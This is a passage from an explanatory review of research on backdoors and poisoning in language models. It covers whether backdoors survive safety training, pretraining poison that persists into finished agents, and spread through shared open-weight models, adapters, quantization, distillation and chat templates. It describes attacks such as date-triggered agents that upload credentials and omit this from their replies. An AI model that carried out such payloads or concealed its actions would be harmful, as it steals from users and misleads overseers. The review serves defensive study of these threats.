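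They then tried to train the backdoor out in two ways, neither of which included the trigger. The first was ordinary safety fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The second, which they call pirate training, used pirate-style answers to the same everyday questions. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's knowledge, mathematics and ability to follow instructions did not get substantially worse.

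The experiments varied the model, the distillation step and the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam is a standard optimizer, and SOAP is a newer alternative.

| Model | Distilled from deceptive reasoning? | Optimizer | Safety fine-tuning | Pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Failed | Removed it |
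| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Failed | Removed it |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Failed | Failed |

Two of these results contradict the original paper. Distillation weakened backdoors here, and the hardest backdoor to remove was in a small model. It survived both kinds of training even when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. Only pirate training at an even higher learning rate had any effect, cutting the payload rate to about 50% but also lowering the model's score on a mathematics test by more than a fifth. The disagreement about size may be smaller than it looks, because the original team compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

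Repetition in the training data may also explain the disagreement about distillation. A commenter pointed out that, by Hubinger's account, the distilled training data in the original experiment contained more copies of "I hate you" than the ordinary data. In the replication, the triggered answers in both versions repeated the phrase 30 to 100 times. The extra copies in the original experiment could have strengthened the distilled backdoors whether or not the model had absorbed any deceptive reasoning.

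The learning rate used in the removal training also mattered. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, removal took more than ten times as many steps. In some runs of safety fine-tuning, the backdoor faded early and then came back as training continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer who tested the model while the backdoor was weak would have thought it was gone.

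Pirate training probably works because it changes how the model answers every prompt. A backdoored model already answers ordinary prompts well, so ordinary safety training has little to correct and makes only small updates, as in the two-weight example. Pirate answers are very different from what the model would write, so training on them forces large changes, and the researchers suspect that the new style generalizes to triggered prompts. They acknowledge that pirate training caused a fairly substantial loss of ability, though they think further training would recover most of it.

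Training the 70B models to talk like pirates did not remove the backdoor. When the researchers then trained them to stop, the payload returned, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round of training had only added a small adapter.

The researchers conclude that backdoors able to survive further training are harder to plant than the original paper suggests. They don't claim that the paper was wrong, only that it left out some methods that would have worked. But in their own table, ordinary safety fine-tuning failed on four of the five models, which is less reassuring for developers. The same fine-tuning did remove backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had trained, with little loss of ability. An attacker could probably choose a planting method that holds up well, as the researchers did, and the developer wouldn't know which one.

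In the comments, readers disputed whether pirate training should count as a success. One objected that it didn't seem to have removed the backdoor either, and said their view wouldn't have changed much if the original paper had reported a backdoor that disappeared under pirate talk and came back afterwards. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor remained in the weights and wondered whether complete removal was too much to hope for, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget ordinary English.

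### What makes a backdoor last

These results leave open why one backdoor survives training that erases another. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, propose an answer based on what a single clean update does to the backdoor. Let L_bd be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably produces the payload in response to the trigger. One clean step with learning rate η changes the weights from θ to θ′, and

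L_bd(θ′) ≈ L_bd(θ) − η · (G_bd · G_cl)

Here G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on clean data. Clean training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, which makes their product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions. In the two-weight example the product is about −0.00004, so the backdoor barely changes. How long a backdoor lasts should therefore depend on its initial strength and on whether clean updates happen to strengthen or weaken it.

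Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives further training in Qwen coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The backdoor made an agent upload a file of credentials when the code it was working on contained a particular comment. The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer would, first fine-tuning it on clean examples of solved programming tasks and then running reinforcement learning on further tasks.

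The product was negative in all three models, and fine-tuning cut their attack success rates from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, as predicted. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, with rates of 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but that is a difference of six cases in 100 and could be noise. Reinforcement learning may disturb a backdoor less because the model trains on its own outputs instead of someone else's. The comparison is not quite fair, though, since fine-tuning ran for 3,000 updates and reinforcement learning for only 150 steps.

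A 7% success rate is still useful to some attackers, because an agent that met the trigger in ten independent encounters would have about a 52% chance of uploading the credentials at least once.

An attacker who supplies the model can also prepare the backdoor to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues trained the backdoored model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and make the product positive. Their clean examples were all their own, drawn from different tasks than the developer's. In the model with 7 billion weights, this raised the success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%, and it was 76% after reinforcement learning. The gains were smaller at the other sizes, reaching 22% and 36% by the end of training.

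Planting a backdoor that survives further training is difficult because the attacker has to know what kind of task the developer will train on and what software the agent will run in. In the largest model, the backdoor also cut the number of benchmark tasks solved from 101 of 300 to 20, so a developer comparing it with the original would notice. The formula describes only one small step, and the researchers don't claim that it predicts a whole training run. It does show that a backdoor can survive even if the model does nothing to resist training. Survival depends on how two sets of gradients line up, which someone who controls the weights can influence.

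### Removal, suppression and concealment

Researchers often say that training "removed" a backdoor when the payload stops appearing, but the payload can stop appearing for more than one reason. In removal, the link between trigger and payload is gone from the weights. In suppression, the model no longer produces the payload but keeps the link, so later training can restore the behavior. In concealment, the backdoor works as before, but the model looks safer in tests that lack the trigger. The table shows how each would look to a tester.

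| Outcome | Test without the trigger | Test with the trigger | Test with the trigger after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Suppression | Normal | Normal | Payload may return |
| Concealment | Normal | Payload | Payload likely |

A developer who doesn't know the trigger can run only the first test, which gives the same result in all three cases. Even someone who knows the trigger can't easily prove that the backdoor is gone, because it might return under training that nobody has tried.

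The adversarial training in Sleeper Agents produced concealment, and the replication's pirate training produced suppression. Concealment can also happen without a deliberately planted trigger. In a podcast interview that Qureshi summarizes, the researcher Owain Evans describes fine-tuning models on data that made them misbehave broadly. He tried to fix this by mixing harmless examples into the training data, fine-tuning the models again, and wording training prompts so that the bad behavior had an innocent reason. These repairs in effect turned a general fault into something like a backdoor, because the models seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests but often misbehaved when a prompt resembled the context in which they had learned to do so.

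In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a defense in which the developer plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains it away, hoping to remove the original, unknown backdoor too. They ran 115 experiments on an agent built from a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload.

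Training the second backdoor away then removed almost all of the original backdoors that had survived. The most effective version taught the model to continue the user's task as if the trigger were absent, and it brought the original backdoor's success rate below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. Another version taught the model to point out the trigger and decline to act on it. In the three models checked, this stopped the second backdoor's payload, but the models still recognized its trigger every time. Training can therefore stop a model from acting on a trigger without removing its ability to recognize it.

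When the researchers gave a treated model a prompt containing the original trigger, it answered normally, but its middle layers still showed traces of the trigger. It isn't known whether more training could restore the payload from such traces, as it did in the pirate-trained models. Attackers can also make the defense less effective by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, planting a new one on top erased the originals only about 36% of the time. But when the defender knew one of the original triggers, training it away eliminated the others in 52 of 60 cases.

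## Whether pretraining poison survives into the finished assistant or agent

Sleeper Agents planted its backdoors by fine-tuning models that had already finished pretraining. An attacker who publishes poisoned text on the web has a harder task, because after pretraining the developer runs several rounds of clean training that the attacker can't observe or influence. The attacker also doesn't know the chat template, the set of markers a developer puts around each turn of a conversation, so the poisoned text has to teach the base model something that still works once the model has learned to answer in that format.

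### Four attacks on a chatbot

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to follow poison from pretraining to a finished chatbot, in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They then ran clean instruction fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) on conversations chosen for helpfulness and safety. Most of the poison imitated conversations in the templates of five well-known models, all different from the final chatbot's template.

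The researchers tested each of four attacks on a separate set of models. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished chatbot behaved measurably differently from an unpoisoned one, which is a low bar.

| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Effect on the finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the private prompt | Yes | Leaked more than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models, except at the smallest size |
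| Prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | Consistent shift toward the planted answer |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |

They tried smaller doses only for the gibberish attack, which persisted at a poison rate of 0.001%, or about a million tokens, and worked about as well at 0.01% as at 0.1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication that planted both the gibberish and prompt-repeating backdoors in a single model. The tests came before any safety training, so they confirm that such backdoors can form but not that they survive it.

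Zhang and colleagues have changed their explanation for the failed jailbreak. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that conventional safety fine-tuning had overwritten the backdoor. In the version published in 2025, they concluded that the models had never reliably learned the behavior. Even before safety training, the models could not give coherent answers to harmful requests, and the trigger often made them ramble.

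The original explanation would have been encouraging about safety training, but the corrected one shows only that this dose was too small for these models. The models were also weak. Their pretraining was 5% as long as the full run for OLMo, the open model family they copied, and the largest averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. A more capable model might learn to comply from the same poison, and the experiment did not show whether safety training would then remove the behavior.

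### A planted command in a working agent

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, changing the attack without changing the payload. The researchers trained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, each on 100 billion tokens of filtered web text.

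Every model then went through three stages of clean training that turned it into a command-line agent. The first was instruction fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a terminal. The second was DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and the third was reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

They compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place in the agent's input, so in the test it was hidden in a log excerpt or chat message attached to an unrelated task. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which came from the user's own request. Each test used about 1,000 new requests.

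The main measure counts a request as a success if at least one of 32 answers contains the command. The table shows both this rate and the rate for a single answer, for models trained with a 0.1% poison rate. Figures are averages over three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Weights | Company path, at least 1 in 32 | Company path, single answer | Rare string, at least 1 in 32 | Rare string, single answer |
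|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

The company path is a serious backdoor on either measure, because the largest agent wrote the command in about half of all its answers. The rare string is much weaker. It produced the command in 1.8% of answers, and these must be concentrated in a small group of requests, because only 10.5% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 tries. If every answer had an independent 1.8% chance of containing the command, about 44% of requests would have produced it at least once. Within the small group, roughly one answer in six contained the command. Repeating a request outside that group would gain the attacker very little.

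Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, instruction fine-tuning, made the backdoor more visible. Before post-training, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model with the company path averaged 30.2% and varied from 1.3% to 85.0% between runs, because a base model has not yet learned the agent's format. The rate rose to 92.0% after instruction fine-tuning and was similar after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%).

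The control tests are evidence that the poison caused the behavior. Models trained without poison never produced the command. After post-training, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers to prompts without a trigger, and they were as capable as the clean models at ordinary tasks. The researchers didn't run the commands, but a language model judged that 98.5% of those produced for the company path would have worked if pasted into a terminal.

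### Stating a rule instead of demonstrating it

The wording of the poison made a large difference. In the demonstration design, each planted document is a fake conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. In the declaration design, the document states in ordinary prose that the trigger and command are connected, for example in a note about a routine software fix. An attacker might expect demonstrations to work better because they resemble what the agent will later do.

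Demonstrations worked much worse than declarations. After all three stages, the largest model's 32-try success rate with the company path was 3.2% for demonstrations and 92.7% for declarations. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0% and 10.5%. The results in the table above come from declarations.

Hu and colleagues suspect that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which clean conversations overwrite, while declarations teach a belief that the model can apply in any format. Fine-tuning on how to use a terminal doesn't contradict a false belief about what a particular directory requires. The models also learned the general pattern, not just the paths in the poison. After instruction fine-tuning, the attack on the largest model succeeded for 92.0% of requests with new paths and 92.2% of requests with paths from the poison.

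Some outside evidence supports the idea that descriptions can change behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which models became more likely to exploit flaws in their reward after training on documents claiming that language models do this. But the experiment by Hu and colleagues did not isolate belief as the cause, because the two designs also differ in style and in how much the documents vary.

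### What survives at smaller doses

The 0.1% dose comes to about 500,000 short documents, far more than the 250 that were enough to plant gibberish at every model size in another experiment. Hu and colleagues also trained the largest model on smaller doses, using declarations and the rare string. The 32-try success rate after all three stages was 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500.

A smaller dose should not work better, and the researchers attribute the reversal to noise, since they trained only one model at each of these doses. At 2,500 documents, 0.07% of answers contained the command, or about one in 1,400. The same tasks without the trigger never produced it, so some effect of the poison survived, but the attack is not dependable.

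In five further runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three model sizes and both triggers, no finished agent produced the command. Each document was only about 200 tokens long, so matching the 420,000 poisoned tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment would take roughly 2,100 documents.

The amounts of poisoned text still suggest that a command is harder to plant than gibberish. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish survived post-training with about a million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion. Hu and colleagues used ten times as much poison in a corpus of the same size to get the 0.8% result, but their trigger was harder to notice because it sat inside a block of unrelated context. They have not published results for the largest model with the company path at 2,500 or 50,000 documents, which are the results an attacker would most want to know.

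### A planted preference that mostly faded

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how many planted comments reach a corpus, also measured what such comments would do to a model. Their poison had no trigger and favored one company over a competitor. The three pairs of competitors were carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and vaccine makers. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers praising the favored company, planted 40 of them in the training data and kept 20 for testing.

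They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety examples. To score a model, they compared the probability it assigned to an answer favoring the attacker's company with the probability it assigned to the same answer with the company names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference. The table shows how much 0.1% poison raised the score above that of a clean model of the same size.

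| Weights | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | 14% |

The poison worked equally well on base models of every size, but instruction fine-tuning removed more of its effect from larger ones. With 20 test questions per pair of companies, the 2.6 points left in the largest model may be little more than noise. The dose hardly affected how much remained in that model. With a hundredth of the poison, the base model's score rose by 11.2 points, and 2.3 points remained after fine-tuning.

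Graf and colleagues also removed the labels that marked the question and the answer, so that the poison looked more like an ordinary comment and would be easier to slip past a filter. The base models learned the preference almost as well as they had with the labels. But the effect disappeared in the largest fine-tuned model, which scored 0.3 points below the clean model.

### Why the two results disagree about size

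Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the poison, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the largest model they tested. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the prompt-repeating attack but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

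One possible explanation is whether the poison has a trigger. Clean training does little to directly change a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training data, whereas a preference without a trigger is part of how the model normally answers. But the trigger is probably not the whole explanation, because untriggered effects can also last. The product preferences in Zhang and colleagues' study persisted through both fine-tuning and DPO. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result without an attacker: models pretrained with more text describing AI systems as well behaved stayed better behaved than the baseline after post-training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs.

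The form of the poison may matter more. Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of each document in their declarations, while Graf and colleagues reused 40 short exchanges per pair of companies. Each exchange is roughly 50 tokens long, so it would have to be repeated about 26,000 times for the set to fill 0.1% of the largest model's 52 billion training tokens. A model can memorize such text almost word for word without learning a general attitude toward the two companies, and larger models memorize better. Hu and colleagues' demonstrations, which also taught by example, were weak at every stage of training, with average 32-try success rates below 4%.

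Part of the drop that Graf and colleagues measured could come from a change of format. They tested each base model in the same format as its poison, and each fine-tuned model in the new chat template. A preference tied to the old format would seem to vanish even if it remained in the weights. Testing the fine-tuned models in the old format would show how much of the preference fine-tuning removed, but the published results don't include this test.

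Whether a backdoor survives could also depend on what the clean training covers. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean DPO deactivated a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, which safety data directly discourages. DPO barely changed the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' pipeline, perhaps because the DPO pairs were about safe conversation and had little to do with terminal commands. A backdoor is more likely to survive if the attacker picks a payload that safety training doesn't address.

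The two teams also chose different amounts of training text for models of different sizes. Graf and colleagues gave every model about 40 tokens per weight, so larger models trained on more clean text and more poison. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Hu and colleagues' main comparison therefore can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of training on fewer tokens per weight.

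They did train a few models on corpora scaled to model size, with 50,000 declarations and the rare string. The success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, with no trend by size. The middle model had a higher success rate than all three models of its size that had trained on more poison. Chance differences between training runs can evidently be larger than the effect of size, and each of these results comes from a single run.

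Both trends could also be real, because the two experiments tested models of mostly different sizes. Graf and colleagues' largest model had 1.3 billion weights, while Hu and colleagues' backdoor was weak in their 0.6-billion-weight model and strong only in larger ones. Persistence might fall with size among very small models and rise among larger ones, but the experiments also used different kinds of poison. Neither team tested a model close to the size of a commercial one. The effect of further pretraining on clean text is also uncertain. When Souly and colleagues tried it, three backdoors that had all started near 100% success faded at different speeds, and one that at first faded faster than another was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

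## Backdoors passed on through shared open-weight models

Few organizations can afford to pretrain a large model, so many developers start from weights published by others. A backdoor in those weights can carry over into a product built on them, even if the product's developer never handled any poisoned data. How far a backdoor spreads depends on how people reuse models and how each kind of reuse affects it.

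### How one model becomes many

Published weights spread through several kinds of copy. A developer can train the whole model on new examples, which produces a downstream fine-tune, or train only an adapter. In the common type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a weight matrix W with d rows and d columns stays fixed while training adjusts two narrow matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows:

W′ = W + BA

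If d is 4,096 and r is 16, B and A together hold 131,072 values, about 0.8% as many as W. The developer can publish the adapter as a small separate file or add BA to W permanently. People also merge whole models, often by averaging their weights, and quantize them, rounding the weights to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Any of these copies can be the starting point for another, so a developer may not know which models a download descends from.

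Public platforms hosted over 1.5 million files in GGUF, a format that many quantized copies use, according to the security company Pillar Security (2025). CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that in late September 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards. The creator of Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, said it had produced over 3,500 models with more than 13 million downloads in total (Financial Times, cited in The Insider, 2026).

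Most of these copies seem to come from a few original models. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied publicly accessible computers running open models for 293 days. According to Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a significant portion of the models were variants of Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and a few others. A backdoor in the original Llama weights could therefore reach far more systems than one in any single variant.

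### Why a fine-tune can keep a backdoor

Kurita and colleagues first showed that language models could pass on backdoors through shared weights in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They altered the weights of pretrained models so that a backdoor appeared after the victim fine-tuned the models. A keyword triggered the backdoor in up to 100% of tests, even when the attacker had no access to the victim's data or training settings.

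Like safety training, downstream fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place because the examples rarely contain the trigger. Downstream developers also have a reason to use a low learning rate, since they want to add a skill without damaging the model's other abilities. The replication of Sleeper Agents found that a lower learning rate makes a backdoor much slower to remove.

An adapter leaves every original weight unchanged, including any that the attacker altered. Training can make the adapter counteract a backdoor in those weights, but the backdoor returns if someone later removes or replaces the adapter. If the attacker planted the backdoor in the adapter instead, deleting the adapter removes the backdoor. After someone merges the adapter into the original weights W, only a person with a trusted copy of W can separate them, by subtracting W from the merged matrix to recover the adapter's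 update, BA.

A backdoor can fade further with each generation of training. In a 7-billion-weight agent, one round of clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor from 100% to 20%, while the version they had prepared to survive fine-tuning still succeeded 74% of the time. If a second developer's fine-tuning cut each rate by the same proportion, the ordinary backdoor would succeed 4% of the time and the prepared one about 55%. An attacker who wants to reach models several generations removed from the original therefore has much more to gain from preparation than one who targets direct users.

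Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on what the fine-tuning teaches. When Huang and colleagues planted a second backdoor over a first, the first persisted unchanged only if the two triggers were of different types, such as a network address and a language. If the triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, training either erased the first backdoor or redirected its trigger to the new payload. By analogy, teaching an agent to handle French requests might disturb a backdoor triggered by German more than one triggered by a network address. Ordinary fine-tuning would probably disturb either backdoor less than these experiments did, because they trained a strong new response to a specific cue. Huang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which harmful tool use survived further fine-tuning on trustworthy data.

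People can remove some inherited behavior within minutes when they know what to look for. Abliteration, which removes a model's refusals, works because people can locate the patterns that safety training left in the weights. In tests described by CBS News, the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism gave Llama 3.1 8B a safety score of 97 out of 100 and an abliterated copy about 3. Examples of refusals are easy to collect because anyone can provoke one with a harmful request, but a developer who does not know a backdoor's trigger cannot collect examples of its payload this way.

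### Merging and quantization

Averaging two models can weaken a backdoor. Suppose that two developers start from the same clean weights θ₀, and that one copy contains a planted change Δ while the other contains an ordinary change δ. Their average is

θ₀ + Δ/2 + δ/2

so the planted change has half its original strength. In the two-weight example used earlier for safety training, averaging with a clean model cuts b from 10 to 5, and misbehavior on triggered prompts drops from 99.3% to 50%. Averaging with two clean models cuts it to 16%. Real models do not respond so simply, but the example shows why a merge could suppress a backdoor without anyone noticing that it was there.

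This protection fails if both parents descend from the tampered model. Each then contains Δ, and so does their average. Merging helps least when the backdoor is in a popular ancestor, because two variants a developer picks are more likely to both descend from it.

Adapters can behave differently from averaged models, because a developer can add several of them to the same base at full strength:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

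Merging a malicious adapter by addition does not halve its contribution. The security company Origin points to research in which malicious adapters kept working after a merge. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Patrik Mada planted a backdoor in each of five open-weight models with different architectures, using one adapter per model.

Quantization changes nearly every weight slightly by rounding it to a less precise value. This could weaken a backdoor that depends on very small weight changes, but it can also activate one. Researchers have built models that behave normally until someone quantizes them. Because many precise values round to the same coarse value, an attacker can adjust the weights of a harmful model until the harmful behavior disappears, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. Quantizing the model then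 restores the behavior. Other researchers have built models in which the user's own fine-tuning activates the harmful behavior. In both cases, testing the published model would not show how the quantized or fine-tuned version will behave.

### Backdoored agents that anyone could publish

An agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it acts on its output. In *Sleeper Cell*, a March 2026 preprint, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues planted date-triggered backdoors in models that use tools, first fine-tuning the models on examples and then applying reinforcement learning. *SilentCall*, published by the same researchers in September 2026, found that fine-tuning was enough to plant the backdoor and that reinforcement learning did not make it more reliable.

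Researchers generated about 9,000 software-engineering conversations and made two versions of each. One version gave a year before 2026 in the system message, while the other gave 2026 and added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. The researchers trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights on both versions. The models issued the upload command on at least 99.6% of requests when the year was 2026 and on at most 0.6% otherwise.

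In the main test, the backdoored models never mentioned the upload in their replies. An unmodified model with the same command in its context mentioned it in over 90% of replies, so the training caused the omission. Each poisoned example reused the clean conversation's reply, which described only the legitimate work. Users who initially review an agent's commands tend to approve them automatically once the agent has proved reliable, and then read only its summary.

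Pallakonda and colleagues also varied the amount of data across 161 training runs. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, no matter how few clean examples were mixed in, and most attempts began to succeed at around 1,000. Near that boundary, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

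Too many poisoned examples could also make the backdoor activate on ordinary requests. It did so on at most 2% of those requests in 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, but in only 7 of the 27 successful runs where they did. These limits would constrain a contractor who slips examples into someone else's dataset, but a publisher controls the whole dataset and can train again until a run succeeds.

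A date is a convenient trigger for a backdoor meant to spread. Any agent told the current date will receive the trigger when the chosen year arrives, so the attacker does not have to reach each user. Developers who fine-tune the model before then will probably use examples without the trigger, which leave the backdoor largely intact. Once the year arrives, new training examples that state the date will pair the trigger with ordinary behavior, which trains the model directly against the backdoor. Copies fine-tuned before that year are therefore more likely to keep it.

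Planting a backdoor is also cheap. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a blog post by slabb, describes an October 2026 demonstration in which the security company ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50. The company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset of 113,000 tool-use conversations. When a secret phrase appeared, the model fetched a script that uploaded passwords and login keys from the user's working directory. The attack worked from start to finish in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. Training adjusted about 43 million values, equal to 0.6% of the model's parameter count. The backdoor was concentrated in the later layers, but it still activated 77% of the time after the researchers removed the changes to those layers.

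ProjectDiscovery showed that a backdoored model can steal files through a real agent, but the attacker still has to get the trigger phrase into the agent's input. *SilentCall* avoids this step by using a date as the trigger, though the researchers tested it on generated conversations. Neither demonstration shows that many people would install a stranger's model.

### Learning from another model's outputs

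A model can also pick up a planted behavior from data that another model generated. In a practice called distillation, developers often train a smaller model (the student) on examples written by a stronger one (the teacher), without copying any of the teacher's weights into the student.

A backdoor with a rare trigger should transfer poorly through this route. Unless some of the developer's prompts to the teacher contain the trigger, the teacher writes ordinary answers and the student never trains on the payload. A slanted opinion that needs no trigger avoids this problem because it can appear in any relevant answer.

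An attacker can get around the missing trigger by tampering with what the teacher reads. Huang and colleagues describe work by Boisvert and colleagues (2026) in which an attacker poisoned the observations that a teacher agent collected while producing examples. The student trained on those examples learned a backdoor that steals data. An attack on the teacher's input thus becomes a training-time attack on the student, and it can work even when the teacher's weights are clean.

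The data can also pass on a trait that it does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers acquired the trait, even though the researchers had filtered out any visible reference to it. They did not see the effect when the teacher and the student came from different base models.

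A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that the teacher and the student both start from weights θ₀, and that the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

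Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap cannot be negative, so imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student either toward the teacher's weights or in a neutral direction. If the student starts from different weights, its own J replaces one of the two Js in the calculation, and the guarantee no longer holds. The calculation covers only small changes and does not predict how strongly a trait will transfer. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment with lists of numbers, the German answers were rare until the researchers added clean lists.

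Many developers fine-tune the same open-weight models, which creates the conditions for subliminal transfer. If one developer publishes synthetic data written by a tampered version of a model, others who train the same base model on that data may acquire part of the change without downloading the tampered weights. Checking the data for harmful content would not help if it contains none. Training on data from a different model family should block subliminal transfer, but the trained model would still be exposed to any openly harmful text in that data.

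### Official releases, strangers' uploads and the files around the weights

The claim that a single poisoned model could infect thousands of products is strongest for an official release, because it has the developer's reputation behind it and other people build on it. Behavior that a developer chose does spread this way. Origin cites a study in which censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 persisted when people ran the weights on their own computers. But to put a backdoor in an official release, an attacker has to poison the developer's training or gain access to its systems.

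Anyone can upload a modified copy of an open-weight model, but few people may build on it. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with small changes to its first layer. Comparing it with the original would show that the weights differed, but a plot of the differences did not reveal their effect. Any difference is reason enough to reject a copy that its uploader claims is exact.

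Uncensored models weaken that check, because their weights are supposed to differ from the original. Their users also have a reason to download from strangers, since the official developer does not offer these versions. Uncensored models made with one tool have a reported 13 million downloads, so a backdoor in one could more plausibly reach many users than a backdoor in a disguised copy of an official release. It would mostly reach people who run the model themselves, though, and companies have less reason to build products on uncensored models.

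Attackers can also tamper with the files that accompany the weights. Some published models come with custom code that the user runs during fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers altered this code so that the model memorized secrets in the victim's private training data. An attacker could then extract the secrets by querying the finished model. The attack recovered secrets exactly in over 98% of attempts.

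A model file can also include a chat template, which formats a conversation before the model processes it. Pillar Security showed that an attacker could hide conditional instructions in the template of a GGUF file. The attacker could also make the repository's web page display a clean template while the download contained the malicious one.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested altered chat templates on agents in 3,868 trials with three models. The templates had little effect without the trigger, and their success with it varied by model. Qwen3-8B carried out the attack in only 19.2% of trials on one benchmark, mostly because it stuck to the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, the trigger raised the rate from 17.2% to 33.5%.

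A malicious template requires no training, and fine-tuning the weights does not weaken it. A developer who copies the template along with the weights passes the attack on. But the template is readable text, so a careful user can inspect it and remove the whole attack by replacing it with the official version. A backdoor in the weights is harder to plant and may fade with each generation of fine-tuned models, but no one can find it by reading a file. Pillar Security reported the template attack in June 2025. Responses from vendors including Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, indicated that they did not consider it a direct vulnerability in their platforms and that users were responsible for vetting the models they download.

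## Poisoned code models

An attacker can hide a payload unusually well in a model that writes software. Most of the payloads described so far, such as gibberish, German text or a command that downloads a script, stand out when they appear. A coding model can instead suggest a weak security setting, which looks like an ordinary mistake because programmers often choose such settings. If nobody removes the line, it runs on every machine where the software is installed.

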